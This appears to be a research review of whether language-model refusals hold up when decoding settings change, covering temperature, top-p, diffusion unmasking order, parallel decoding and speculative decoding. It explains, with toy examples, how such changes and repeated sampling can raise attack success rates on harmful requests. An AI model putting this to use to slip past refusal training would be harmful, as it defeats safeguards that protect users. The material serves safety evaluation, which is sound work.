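# Do safety guarantees survive changes to inference-time decoding schedules?

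## What is a decoding schedule, and what would it mean for safety to survive a change to it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns probabilities for the next word or for words missing from a gap. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on a separate procedure that turns the probabilities into text. The decoding schedule is the full set of choices in that procedure: how much randomness to allow, what order to write the words in, how many to write at once, and whether to revise any of them. Whoever runs the model can often change these choices without changing the weights.

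Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and test the refusals by running the model under some schedule. A safety guarantee survives a change of schedule if the model still refuses when someone runs the same weights under a different one. Refusals can fail this test in ordinary models, which write from left to right, but the problem is greater for diffusion language models, both open and commercial, which start from a blank response and can in principle fill it in any order. Some safety methods for diffusion models depend on the fill order that researchers happened to observe. The clearest example is middle-token alignment, which concentrates safety training on the middle of the response.

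### Decoding in left-to-right models

A left-to-right (autoregressive) model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 entries. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Choosing one requires a decoding method, because neural language models "are not inherently generative" (*Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, 2023). In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) divides decoding into two operations, first reshaping the distribution and then drawing one token from the result. The token joins the context and the cycle repeats.

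Greedy decoding skips the draw and always takes the most probable token. Temperature, written T, reshapes the distribution by raising each probability to the power 1/T and renormalising, so that the new values again sum to one:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Lower values shift probability towards the most likely token, and higher values flatten the distribution. Suppose a model can begin its reply to a harmful request with only two tokens: one that starts a refusal, with probability 0.9, and one that starts an answer, with probability 0.1. With the same weights, the model picks the answer token about once in eighty runs at T = 0.5, once in ten at T = 1, once in four at T = 2, and never under greedy decoding.

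Two further settings truncate the distribution. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9 or 0.95, so the number kept varies with how spread out the distribution is. Decoders use these settings because temperature alone leaves every token some chance of being sampled. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each position, a 500-token response will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model then conditions on it for the rest of the text.

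The settings also interact. Decoders conventionally apply temperature first, then top-k, then top-p. In the two-token example, a top-p of 0.9 at T = 1 removes the answer token because the refusal token reaches the threshold by itself. At T = 2 the refusal token has a probability of only 0.75, so top-p keeps both tokens and the answer token retains its probability of 0.25. Readers therefore learn little from being told that an evaluation used a top-p of 0.9 unless they also know the temperature.

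### How a masked diffusion model writes a response

Most of the safety research on diffusion language models concerns the masked kind, and much of it uses LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. Its training takes a piece of text, picks a masking ratio t at random between 0 and 1, and replaces each token with a blank, the mask, with probability t. The network sees what remains, on both sides of every gap, and learns to predict the missing tokens. The loss is

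$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[x_t^i = \mathrm{M}]\,\log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

Here $x_0$ is the original text of L tokens, $x_t$ is the masked version, M is the mask, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ restricts the sum to masked positions. The factor 1/t keeps heavily masked texts from dominating the total. Fine-tuning to follow instructions uses the same loss but masks only the response. The formula doesn't favour any order for filling in the masked tokens. The network is trained on gaps of every size and pattern, and the order is set only during generation.

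Generation begins with a response made entirely of masks. At each step, the network predicts a token for every masked position, and the decoder keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. The kept predictions become committed tokens, and later steps condition on them. The invented example below has six positions and three steps, with two tokens kept per step. A dot stands for a mask.

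| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| Step 1, predicted | Sorry | , | I | can | help | . |
| Step 1, kept | Sorry | · | · | · | · | . |
| Step 2, predicted | Sorry | , | I | cannot | help | . |
| Step 2, kept | Sorry | · | I | cannot | · | . |
| Step 3, kept | Sorry | , | I | cannot | help | . |

At step 1, the network predicted position 4 before "Sorry" had been placed in position 1, and "can" was slightly more probable than any other token. The decoder discarded that prediction. By step 2, "Sorry" was in the context and the prediction had changed. A decoder that filled all six positions in a single step would have kept "can", and the response would have been an offer to help.

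The hazard in that last case comes from parallel decoding, in which the decoder fills several positions in one step and predicts each without knowing the others. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives a grammatical example. "They sell" and "She sells" are both good openings, but independent predictions can combine them into "She sell". If the schedule fixes the number of tokens per step in advance, that number follows from the number of steps. The decoder can instead keep every prediction above a confidence threshold, as *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes, so the pace varies from one response to the next.

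The unmasking order is the sequence in which positions receive their tokens. It can run left to right, right to left or at random, but more often it depends on the model's predictions. The common default is confidence-based unmasking, which keeps the highest-probability predictions at each step. Papers also call this low-confidence remasking because it masks the remaining predictions again. Other rules use the margin between the top two candidates, or the entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is. Block decoding splits the response into blocks and finishes each one before starting the next, with free order inside the block. Response length is also a setting, because the process starts with a fixed number of masks.

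These choices can greatly affect a model's ability. Nie and colleagues ran the instruction-tuned LLaDA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 512 positions and 256 steps, and changed only the rule for which tokens to keep. Random selection scored 72.0%, confidence-based unmasking over the whole response scored 12.9%, and the same confidence rule inside blocks of 32 tokens scored 73.8%. The 12.9% score was low because fine-tuning had padded short responses with end-of-text tokens. The network learned to predict these tokens with high confidence, so the confidence rule filled the response with them. The base model, which never saw that padding, did better with the confidence rule than without it (64.7% against 52.3%). A schedule can therefore interact badly with a training detail that seems unrelated to decoding. Response length hardly mattered in their tests, with accuracy between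 73.8% and 75.3% at 256, 512 and 1,024 positions. These tests didn't measure safety, but they are a reason not to assume that refusals are unaffected by the schedule.

Even the name of a schedule can mislead. Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility*, found that the literature uses "confidence-based decoding" for two different rules. The common default draws a token at every masked position and then keeps the draw with the highest probability. The alternative first chooses the position whose top token has the highest probability, then draws a token there and keeps whatever comes up. At temperature zero the two rules coincide. Above zero they differ wildly, because under the default an unlikely draw survives only if no other position has produced a likelier one. If c is the probability of the top token after temperature and m positions are competing,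 then in the simplest case, with the same independent distribution at every position, the chance of committing anything other than the top token is

$$(1-c)^m \ \text{ under the default, against } \ 1-c \ \text{ under the alternative.}$$

With 128 independent positions, each giving its top token a probability of just 0.1, the chance of committing a different token at the first step is 0.000139%, compared with 90% when only one position is sampled. Positions in real text are not independent, but Jeon and colleagues saw the same suppression in LLaDA, where the default rule still committed mostly top tokens as they raised the temperature. A safety test that sweeps the temperature of a diffusion model under the default rule may therefore explore much less than the same sweep on a left-to-right model.

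### Two meanings of "remasking"

In the loop above, the decoder remasks only the predictions it does not keep. A committed token stays to the end, right or wrong. Wang and colleagues call such a token "locked-in", a limitation that masked diffusion shares with left-to-right generation.

Revising committed tokens is a different operation, although papers use the same word for it. The sampler of Wang and colleagues gives each committed token a probability σ of returning to the masked state at each step, after which the network predicts it afresh. Setting σ to zero recovers the ordinary loop. The sampler works on existing weights without retraining, so an operator can add revision to a model whose developer never tested the model with revision. *MDPO* (2025) instead tracks the highest confidence each position has reached and remasks the positions where it is lowest. Revision also lets generation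 run for more steps than the response has positions, as *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), a survey of the field, points out. The distinction matters for safety because under the ordinary loop an early token, whether refusing or harmful, remains as context for everything that follows, while revision can remove it.

### Refusals and how researchers score them

Refusal training usually combines supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example refusals, with preference optimisation, which rewards responses that people or a reward model prefer. Both act on the weights. The standard score is the attack success rate: the share of harmful test requests that yield a response judged harmful. For N requests with responses $y_1, \dots, y_N$, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, write it as

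$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{Judge}(y_j) = \text{harmful}]$$

Some papers use the term only for tests that include a deliberate attack and use "harmfulness rate" for other tests, but many use the term for both. The judge is normally another language model, and the choice of judge affects the results. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) scored responses from Llama 3.1 8B with two judges and found that the share of prompts with inconsistent verdicts across repeated runs was 32% with one and 27.3% with the other. A difference of a few points between two schedules is therefore weak evidence that the schedule affected safety if the judge changed as well.

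One reason to expect refusals to be sensitive to decoding is that safety training mainly changes the start of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this shallow alignment. It compared, token by token along harmful responses, the probabilities from safety-trained models with those from their base versions, which had no safety training. The probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. In another test, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests in a benchmark of 330, but to only 2.1% when the experimenters started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". Training can therefore get most of the visible benefit by raising the probability of a few opening words, and the usual process does little to change the rest of the response. People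 rarely write example responses that turn into a refusal halfway through, and a model that always opens with a refusal rarely gets far enough into a harmful response to be penalised for it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models in these terms.

In a diffusion model, "the start of the response" can mean either the leftmost tokens or the ones written first, which are the same in a left-to-right model. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, repeated the comparison on LLaDA with 150 harmful prompts, tracking tokens by the order in which they were generated instead of their position in the text. Under left-to-right, confidence-based and random orders, the gap between the safety-trained and base models was large in the earliest steps and then shrank quickly. They conclude that the alignment is not robust to order. However, a similar pattern under all three orders is evidence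 about how far into generation the alignment extends, and finding out whether refusals change with the order would require a separate measurement. The result does suggest that safety in these models depends on the early steps, and the schedule determines which positions are filled in those steps.

### Three things that people call a guarantee

R(θ, s) is the attack success rate of weights θ under schedule s, with the test requests and the judge held fixed. In the loosest sense, a "guarantee" is a single measured value, R(θ, s₀), where s₀ is the schedule the evaluators ran. Nearly all published safety results are of this kind. Larsen notes that the standard benchmarks typically try each prompt once, with one random seed and one temperature. Such a value can be sound as a description of s₀, but applying it to another schedule requires either a new measurement or an argument that the two schedules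 produce nearly the same text.

A stronger claim covers a stated range of schedules S:

$$\max_{s \in S} R(\theta, s) \le \varepsilon$$

A safety property that meets this standard is schedule-robust over S, and the claim is meaningless unless S is specified. Larsen tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, under four temperatures with five seeds each. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received different verdicts in different runs. The possible verdicts were refusal, partial answer and full answer, so not every change was a full failure. An average can hide these changes, since R may stay the same while different prompts fail in each run. Evaluators can also test only some of the schedules in S, so the worst rate they find is a lower bound on the true maximum.

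The strictest sense is a proved bound with its assumptions written out. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, fix a model, a prompt, a response length, a judge and a sampling procedure, and ask for the probability p of a harmful response. A classical method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, bounds p from repeated independent samples. If n samples contain no harmful response, then with confidence of at least 1 − α,

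$$p \le 1 - (\alpha/2)^{1/n}$$

If a thousand samples contain no harmful output, then p, the probability of a harmful sample, is below about 0.53% at 99% confidence. The mathematics is exact, but the bound applies only to this prompt under this sampling procedure. With one prompt and one model, Nazeri and colleagues drew no harmful samples at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. A bound computed at 0.7 would remain correct for that temperature, but it would not apply to p at 1.0.

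Their own contribution is a lower bound on the probability of harm that does not depend on which responses happen to be sampled. The method searches the tree of possible continuations for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities, so it can prove that harm is at least that likely but cannot prove that a model is safe. It also assumes that a response with a harmful beginning stays harmful whatever follows, which fits text generated from left to right. A half-filled diffusion response has gaps instead of a beginning, and revision can erase a harmful phrase, so the proof would need reworking for diffusion models. Upper bounds, which would certify safety, come with similar conditions. *C-SafeGen* (2026) computes upper bounds that hold with high probability "given a specific model configuration", and notes that earlier defences that intervene in decoding have no proved bound.

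## Which changes to decoding provably leave a model's behaviour the same?

Very few changes to decoding provably leave a model's behaviour the same. A diffusion language model can fill in tokens in any order without changing how likely each response is, but only if its probabilities are all consistent with a single joint distribution and the decoder samples one token at a time from those unaltered probabilities. A left-to-right model can also use tokens suggested by a smaller model without changing how likely each response is, provided that it accepts or rejects them by an exact rule. Most schedules used in practice break at least one of these conditions.

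Here, "the same behaviour" means that every possible response to a prompt keeps its probability. If a change to the decoding schedule meets this condition, the expected attack success rate also stays the same, whichever judge scores the responses. The condition is stricter than keeping the refusal rate the same, since a schedule can reword most of a model's responses without changing how often it refuses.

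### Why order should not matter

The argument rests on the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole response into a product of one-token probabilities. The split works in any order. For a response of L tokens and any ordering σ of the positions,

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}p\big(x_{\sigma(t)}\mid x_{\sigma(1)},\dots,x_{\sigma(t-1)}\big)$$

A decoder that draws each token from its exact conditional distribution, given the tokens committed so far, produces the response x with probability p(x), because the conditional probabilities multiply to p(x). This holds whether it starts from the left, the right or the middle. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) states the result for exact conditionals and strictly sequential sampling. The temperature must also be 1, because any other value changes the distribution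 the decoder draws from.

The decoder doesn't have to fix the order in advance. It can look at the committed tokens and the network's current probabilities, and pick the next position on that basis. *Any-Order Flexible Length Masked Diffusion* (2025) contains a proof by induction. Write c for the committed tokens and π(i | c) for the chance that the decoder picks masked position i. It then draws a token there and, by the induction hypothesis, fills the remaining positions correctly. The probability of ending with the response x is

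$$\sum_i \pi(i\mid c)\,p(x_i\mid c)\,p(x_{\text{rest}}\mid c,x_i)=p(x\mid c)\sum_i\pi(i\mid c)=p(x\mid c)$$

The last step works because the selection probabilities sum to one. It would fail if the decoder drew the tokens first and then used them to choose a position, because the selection probability would then depend on x.

### One set of probabilities, several different responses

An invented model answers a harmful request in two words. The first is "Sorry" or "Sure" and the second is "no" or "steps". Its exact joint probabilities are 0.30 for "Sorry no", 0.25 for "Sorry steps", 0.05 for "Sure no" and 0.40 for "Sure steps". A judge counts any response containing "steps" as harmful. The table gives the chance of each response under different schedules, rounded to the nearest per cent.

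| Schedule | Sorry no | Sorry steps | Sure no | Sure steps | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, one word at a time, either order | 30 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 65 |
| Greedy, left to right | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy, right to left or most confident first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Greedy, both words at once | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Temperature 0.5, left to right | 35 | 25 | 1 | 39 | 64 |
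| Temperature 0.5, right to left | 22 | 22 | 1 | 56 | 78 |
| Temperature 1, draw both words, keep the likelier, redraw the other | 11 | 34 | 2 | 54 | 88 |
| Temperature 1, both words at once | 19 | 36 | 16 | 29 | 65 |

The first row follows from the chain rule. Working left to right, the decoder draws "Sure" with probability 0.45 and then "steps" with probability 0.40/0.45. Working right to left, it draws "steps" with probability 0.65 and then "Sure" with probability 0.40/0.65. In either order, the probability of drawing both words is 0.40.

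Greedy decoding breaks the equality. Working from the left, it picks "Sorry" (0.55, against 0.45 for "Sure") and then "no", which gives a refusal. Working from the right, it picks "steps" (0.65, against 0.35 for "no") and then "Sure", which gives compliance. Confidence-based unmasking, the common default for diffusion models, also fills in the second word first here, because 0.65 exceeds 0.55. An evaluator who ran only the left-to-right schedule would record an attack success rate of 0% on this prompt, and one who ran the diffusion default would record 100%, even though the weights are the same and the model has no error.

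Moderate temperatures cause a milder version of the same problem. Left to right, a tempered decoder produces a two-word response with probability

$$\frac{p(x_1)^{1/T}}{Z}\cdot\frac{p(x_2\mid x_1)^{1/T}}{Z(x_1)}=\frac{p(x_1,x_2)^{1/T}}{Z\,Z(x_1)}$$

where Z and Z(x₁) are the sums that make each step's probabilities add up to one. The second sum depends on the first word. At T = 0.5 it is about 0.50 after "Sorry" and 0.80 after "Sure", so dividing by it favours "Sorry", the word with the less certain continuation. Right to left, the corresponding sum depends on the second word, and the division favours "steps". At T = 1 every one of these sums equals one and the orders agree. Top-k and top-p also renormalise token by token, so they lose the guarantee in the same way.

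The row with 88% harmful responses fails even though it uses temperature 1, exact probabilities and one committed word at a time, because the choice of position depends on the drawn words. This is the common default rule that Jeon and colleagues identified. The image generator MaskGIT also draws first and selects positions afterwards, as *Unified Multimodal Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes. In the example, a draw of "steps" has probability 0.65 and is always selected first, while a draw of "no" has probability 0.35 and never is, so "no" can enter the response only after the first word is in place.

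The sum in the induction proof gives the exact size of the distortion. The selection probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1 + 0.35 = 1.35 for any response ending in "steps" and to 0.35 for any response ending in "no". This raises the probability of "Sure steps" from 40% to 54% and lowers that of "Sorry no" from 30% to 10.5%. If "no" had been the more likely second word, the rule would have inflated refusals instead. Picking the position before drawing a token restores "Sure steps" to 40%.

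### When the learned probabilities disagree

Unlike the invented model, which had a joint distribution, a masked diffusion model has only a network that makes separate predictions for masked positions, and nothing in its design forces those predictions to be consistent with each other. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) explains why by counting free values. A joint distribution over L positions and a vocabulary of |V| tokens has |V|^L − 1 of them. A left-to-right model specifies exactly that many, but a masked model specifies far more. With two positions and a two-word vocabulary, the joint distribution has three free values, while a masked model gives six: one for each position alone and two for each position given the other.

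*CONTESTS* (2024), a framework for testing such consistency, includes a toy example of a large inconsistency. When the model generates the second word first, it assigns probability 0.9 to "yes" and then 0.9 to "yes" as the first word, so the pair has probability 0.81. When it generates the first word first, it assigns 0.1 to each "yes", so the pair has probability 0.01. Changing the order therefore changes the probability of the response by a factor of 81, even at temperature 1.

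Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, turns this comparison into an exact test. For two masked positions i and j, candidate tokens a and b, and committed tokens c, the test quantity is

$$C_{ij}=\log\frac{q(x_i=a\mid c)\;q(x_j=b\mid c,x_i=a)}{q(x_j=b\mid c)\;q(x_i=a\mid c,x_j=b)}$$

where q stands for the network's predictions. It is zero when both orders give the pair the same probability. Any order can turn into any other by swapping neighbours, and Kim proves that the log-ratio between the probabilities of a response under two orders is the sum of these quantities along the way. All orders agree exactly if and only if every reachable swap gives zero.

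A network that had learned the data's conditionals perfectly would pass, so the directional character of language doesn't by itself cause a failure. Kim lists limited capacity, imperfect training and masking patterns that training rarely covered as causes. The last seems likely to matter for safety, because refusal training can show the network only a small share of the half-filled harmful responses that some schedule might produce. Kim reports no measurements. Testing every swap in a long response would be impractical, but an evaluator with access to a model's probabilities could compute the quantity for the opening words of refusals.

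There is good evidence that real networks' predictions are not consistent. In *DUEL*, Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) showed how to compute the exact probability that a diffusion model generates a given text under a given unmasking rule. Their method applies the rule to the text, revealing the true tokens instead of sampled ones, and adds up their log-probabilities. They used it to answer multiple-choice questions with LLaDA, revealing one token at a time and taking the answer with the highest probability. If the predictions were consistent, the order would not affect any answer's probability, so accuracy would stay the same. On a reading-comprehension test from the US law school entrance exam, however, accuracy was 60.2% under confidence-based order and 65.1% under left-to-right order. The averages over six tasks were 56.8% and 58.5%. Neither greedy choices nor parallel decoding can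 explain the gap, because the decoder did not generate any text.

Decoding order matters more for some tasks than for others. In *Scheduling Thoughts*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) froze LLaDA's weights and trained a small separate network to choose which position to decode next. Accuracy rose from 64% to 76% on GSM8K's mathematics problems, but only from 39.5% to 41% on MBPP's programming problems. They also prove that if the model were perfect, every order policy would reach the same minimum of their training loss, so learning an order helps only because the model is imperfect.

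Zhang and colleagues describe how the imperfections add up. Let ε(h) be the divergence between the model's next-token distribution and the true one after the partial response h. The total error under order σ is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta^\sigma\,\|\,p\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}_{h\sim p_\theta^\sigma}\big[\varepsilon(h)\big]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. The average is over the partial responses that the model itself produces under σ, so an order that leads early into unfamiliar contexts accumulates more error. This gives some reason to fill in easy tokens first, if the model errs most where the next token is most uncertain. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of order on ten-digit addition, where carrying digits makes right-to-left the natural order. Across left-to-right models of different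 sizes, order made almost no difference when the models were close to perfect, and mattered more as their errors grew.

The same reasoning doesn't show that easy-first decoding is safe. Easy-first decoding minimises the distance to the training data's distribution over all text, and a refusal may not be the easiest continuation. Finding out whether it is safe requires experiments that vary the decoding order and count refusals.

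### Filling several positions at once

Parallel decoding causes an error even when every individual probability is exact. In the two-word example, sampling both words at once leaves "Sure" at 45% and "steps" at 65% but treats the two words as independent, so "Sure no" rises from 5% to 16% and "Sorry no" falls from 30% to 19%. The harmful share stays at 65% only because this judge scores a single word, and a judge that scored the combination could give a different rate.

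*Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) separates the two parts of the problem. One is model error, the sum of the network's mistakes at the individual positions. The other is the dependence between those positions, which no improvement to the network can remove. For a set of positions B filled together, its size is the conditional total correlation

$$\mathrm{TC}(X_B\mid c)=\sum_{i\in B}H(X_i\mid c)-H(X_B\mid c)$$

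where H is entropy. It is zero only if the positions are independent given the committed tokens, and about 0.11 in the two-word example, using natural logarithms (the unit is the nat). Parallel filling is exact when it is zero. *Walk fast but be careful* (2026) exploits such a case, random walks on graphs. Once the decoder knows the midpoint of a walk, the two halves are independent, so it can fill positions in both at once. Ordinary prose rarely divides so neatly.

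Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?*, measured the sampler's share of the error by removing model error. They used web text to build an artificial language in which each token depends only on the one before, so that they could calculate the correct probabilities for any pattern of gaps. They gave these probabilities to four published samplers in place of a trained network's predictions. For sequences of 1,024 tokens, all four samplers produced the wrong token-to-token statistics when they used few steps. The error disappeared only as the number of steps approached one per token, and with LLaDA's confidence-based sampler it persisted even then.

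The selection effect from the two-word example could produce that exception, though Tang and colleagues suggest that LLaDA's sampler depends on an interaction with its own trained network. They also found that the sampler's text could score very well on likelihood while its diversity collapsed, so fluent output is poor evidence that a faster schedule has preserved the distribution.

In a trained model, too, filling several tokens at once can do much more damage than changing the order in which tokens are filled. Turok and colleagues scored 1,000 held-out web texts with a 110-million-parameter diffusion model that works in blocks of 16 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives real text a higher probability. At one token per step, four unmasking rules gave perplexities between 21.5 and 22.4. With three of those rules at eight tokens per step, perplexity rose to between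 141 and 240. The small differences at one token per step are only partly reassuring, because short blocks limit how far the orders can diverge and an average over web text could hide a large change on a few harmful requests.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which an average hides frequent errors. They generated blocks of eight bits in which one bit almost always matched the parity of the other seven. A parallel decoder with exact single-bit probabilities broke this rule in nearly half the blocks. As the researchers made violations rarer in the true distribution, the usual divergence, which averages over correct text, stayed between about 11 and 13 nats, while the reverse divergence, which averages over the decoder's output, rose above 70. The reverse divergence is more relevant to safety because harmful text that a model should almost never write contributes little to an average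 over correct text.

Committing even a correct token too early can change the course of generation. Sakurai, Xu and Yoon (2026), in *What Makes a Good Unmasking Policy?*, ran LLaDA greedily and looked for predictions that already matched the final response. Of these, 28.7% would have taken generation into a state that the original run never visited if committed early. The final text may still be the same in such cases, but this is no longer guaranteed.

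Some theory suggests that an error bound could preserve the guarantee. *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* (2026) bounds the total error by the sum of a parallelisation error and a prediction error. The proof ties the prediction error to the training loss by matching how often training visits each masking level to how many tokens the sampler fills at that level. The bound therefore applies to a particular schedule, and an operator who changes the number of tokens per step needs a new bound.

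Turning such a bound into a safety guarantee is harder still. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, the chance of a harmful response can differ between two distributions by at most

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

The inequality guarantees a difference of at most one percentage point only if the divergence over the whole response is at most 0.0002 nats. At 2 nats or more, it places no limit on the difference. *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) describes a sampler that kept the parallel error per token in LLaDA below a chosen threshold, which was 0.01 at its strictest. That is a good result for text quality, but over 1,024 tokens, errors of that size could add up to about 10 nats.

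A decoder can in principle correct its output distribution exactly by proposing a whole block, comparing the block's probability under the proposal with its true joint probability, and accepting or rejecting it. Zhang and colleagues prove that this takes at least e^TC proposals on average, where TC is the total correlation in nats. For a total correlation of 10 nats, that is at least about 22,000 proposals. Revising committed tokens takes less computation and can remove visible inconsistencies, but they show that in general no finite number of rounds guarantees the right distribution.

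Developers mostly respond by giving up some parallelism. According to *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the diffusion models that come closest to the quality of left-to-right generation tend to use small blocks. One of them, OpenPangu-7B-Diffusion, is most accurate when it uses blocks of four tokens and commits one token per step. Refusal rates measured in that configuration would be weak evidence of how the same weights behave in a faster mode.

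### Speculative decoding

Left-to-right models have a way of saving time that does come with an exact guarantee. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large target model checks them all in one pass. Suppose the draft gives a token x probability q(x) and the target gives it p(x). Under rejection sampling, the decoder accepts a proposed x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). After a rejection, it draws a replacement in proportion to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). The probability that x comes out is then

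$$\min\big(p(x),q(x)\big)+\max\big(0,\,p(x)-q(x)\big)=p(x)$$

The first term covers accepted proposals, and the second covers replacements. The second term needs no further scaling because the overall chance of a rejection equals the sum of max(0, p − q) over all tokens, which cancels the normalising constant of the replacement distribution. The result therefore does not depend on the draft model.

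Suppose the target model would start a refusal with probability 0.9 and an answer with probability 0.1, while a badly aligned draft model has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The draft proposes the answer token 80% of the time, and the decoder accepts an eighth of those proposals, so it outputs an accepted answer token 10% of the time. The draft proposes the refusal token the other 20% of the time, and the decoder always accepts it. The decoder rejects the remaining 70% of proposals and always replaces them with the refusal token. The final probabilities are 90% refusal and 10% answer, exactly the target's own, so a poor draft only slows decoding.

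Relaxed acceptance rules, such as typical acceptance, give up this property for speed. They keep a proposed token if the target model gives it a high enough probability. With a threshold of 0.05 in the example, the decoder would accept every answer token the draft model proposed, and the share of answers would rise from 10% to 80%. Relaxed rules don't always do this much damage, but they make safety depend partly on the draft model's alignment.

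In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether a draft model's behaviour affects safety results in practice. The study first compared each target model alone with the same target plus a draft, using 16,783 paired samples from three pairs of Llama and Qwen models. The prompts included harmful requests, jailbreak attempts, and tests of bias and truthfulness. A 48,072-sample expansion then varied the draft model, random seed, numerical precision and target size. The study counted safety rates as no different if they agreed to within three percentage points.

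The harshest test used a draft retrained to prefer harmful responses. On its own, this draft refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the original. Paired with the unchanged target, it produced byte-identical output across 4,006 samples. In the expansion's matched comparisons, refusal of harmful requests changed most after a switch of numerical precision, falling from 79% to 78%. That switch left only 36% to 53% of outputs identical (the abstract gives these figures as the share that changed), yet every safety rate stayed within the margin. The largest change on any safety test was in one Qwen pair's resistance to jailbreaks, which rose from 40.8% to 43.5%.

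Decoding changes that provably preserve a model's behaviour do so only up to rounding error. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. In the original paired samples with strict rejection sampling, 9.3% of outputs differed from the target model's own, and 10 of 2,859 switched between safe and unsafe according to the automatic classifier.

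The screen is less extensive than its sample count suggests. Half of the expansion, 24,036 samples, repeated the core tests with new random seeds. Seeds have no effect under greedy decoding, and the outputs were identical. Another 4,006 samples came from a 70-billion-parameter target model that Kadadekar never ran without its draft model, so there is no baseline to compare them with. For a single model pair, the core tests could reliably detect only differences of at least 7 to 8 points.

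The main limit is temperature. Kadadekar confines the result to temperature zero, one version of one serving program (vLLM 0.19), the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and the two acceptance rules tested. At temperature zero, strict and relaxed acceptance both nearly require the target's own top token, so a harmful draft can barely influence the output. The screen is a useful check that the software implements the rule correctly, but it does not show what relaxed acceptance does to refusals at the higher temperatures where the draft could matter.

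## Can sampling settings alone break refusals in left-to-right models?

Sampling settings alone can break refusals, but less often than the best-known results suggest. Raising the temperature makes a model more likely to answer a request that it nearly always refuses. However, the experiments with the largest apparent effects also sampled dozens of responses to each request and counted the worst one, which can raise the attack success rate even when the settings stay the same. When the number of responses per request is equal, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 often makes little difference to the average attack success rate. Exceptions include some reasoning models and some jailbreak attacks, which are inputs designed to get past refusals.

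### What temperature and repetition do to a refusal

Suppose a model can open its reply to a harmful request in only two ways, with a refusal (probability 0.99) or an answer (probability 0.01). With only two openings, temperature T raises the odds of an answer to the power 1/T. At T = 2 the odds against an answer fall from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1, so the chance of an answer rises from 1% to about 9%. Repetition can do the same without any change of temperature. If each draw has a probability p of being an answer, the chance that K independent draws include at least one is

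$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Ten draws at T = 1 give a 9.6% chance, about the same as a single draw at T = 2. A hundred draws at T = 1 give a 63% chance.

Repeated sampling can only add failures, but raising the temperature moves the chance of an answer towards 50% for every request. The model then answers more often where it usually refuses and less often where it usually answers. The table shows the chance of an answer for four invented requests, each with the same two possible response openings.

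| | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request A | 0% | 0.01% | 1% | 9% |
| Request B | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% |
| Request C | 100% | 69% | 60% | 55% |
| Request D | 100% | 99% | 90% | 75% |
| Average | 50% | 42% | 40% | 41% |

An evaluator who drew one response per request would see almost no difference between T = 1 and T = 2, even though request A is nine times as likely to get an answer at T = 2 and its risk over ten draws rises from 10% to 62%. A temperature effect can therefore go unnoticed unless evaluators draw many responses per request and count the request as a failure if any of them answers it. Greedy decoding isn't always the safest choice, because it always answers a request that the model would answer 60% of the time when sampling.

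Top-p can make the change sudden. With a top-p of 0.95, the decoder removes the answer to request A at every temperature up to about 1.56. Just above that, the answer returns with a probability of about 5%. Top-k removes the answer only when k is 1. This may partly explain why *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025), which searched for harmful responses from Llama 3.1 8B, found them more often with top-k than with top-p.

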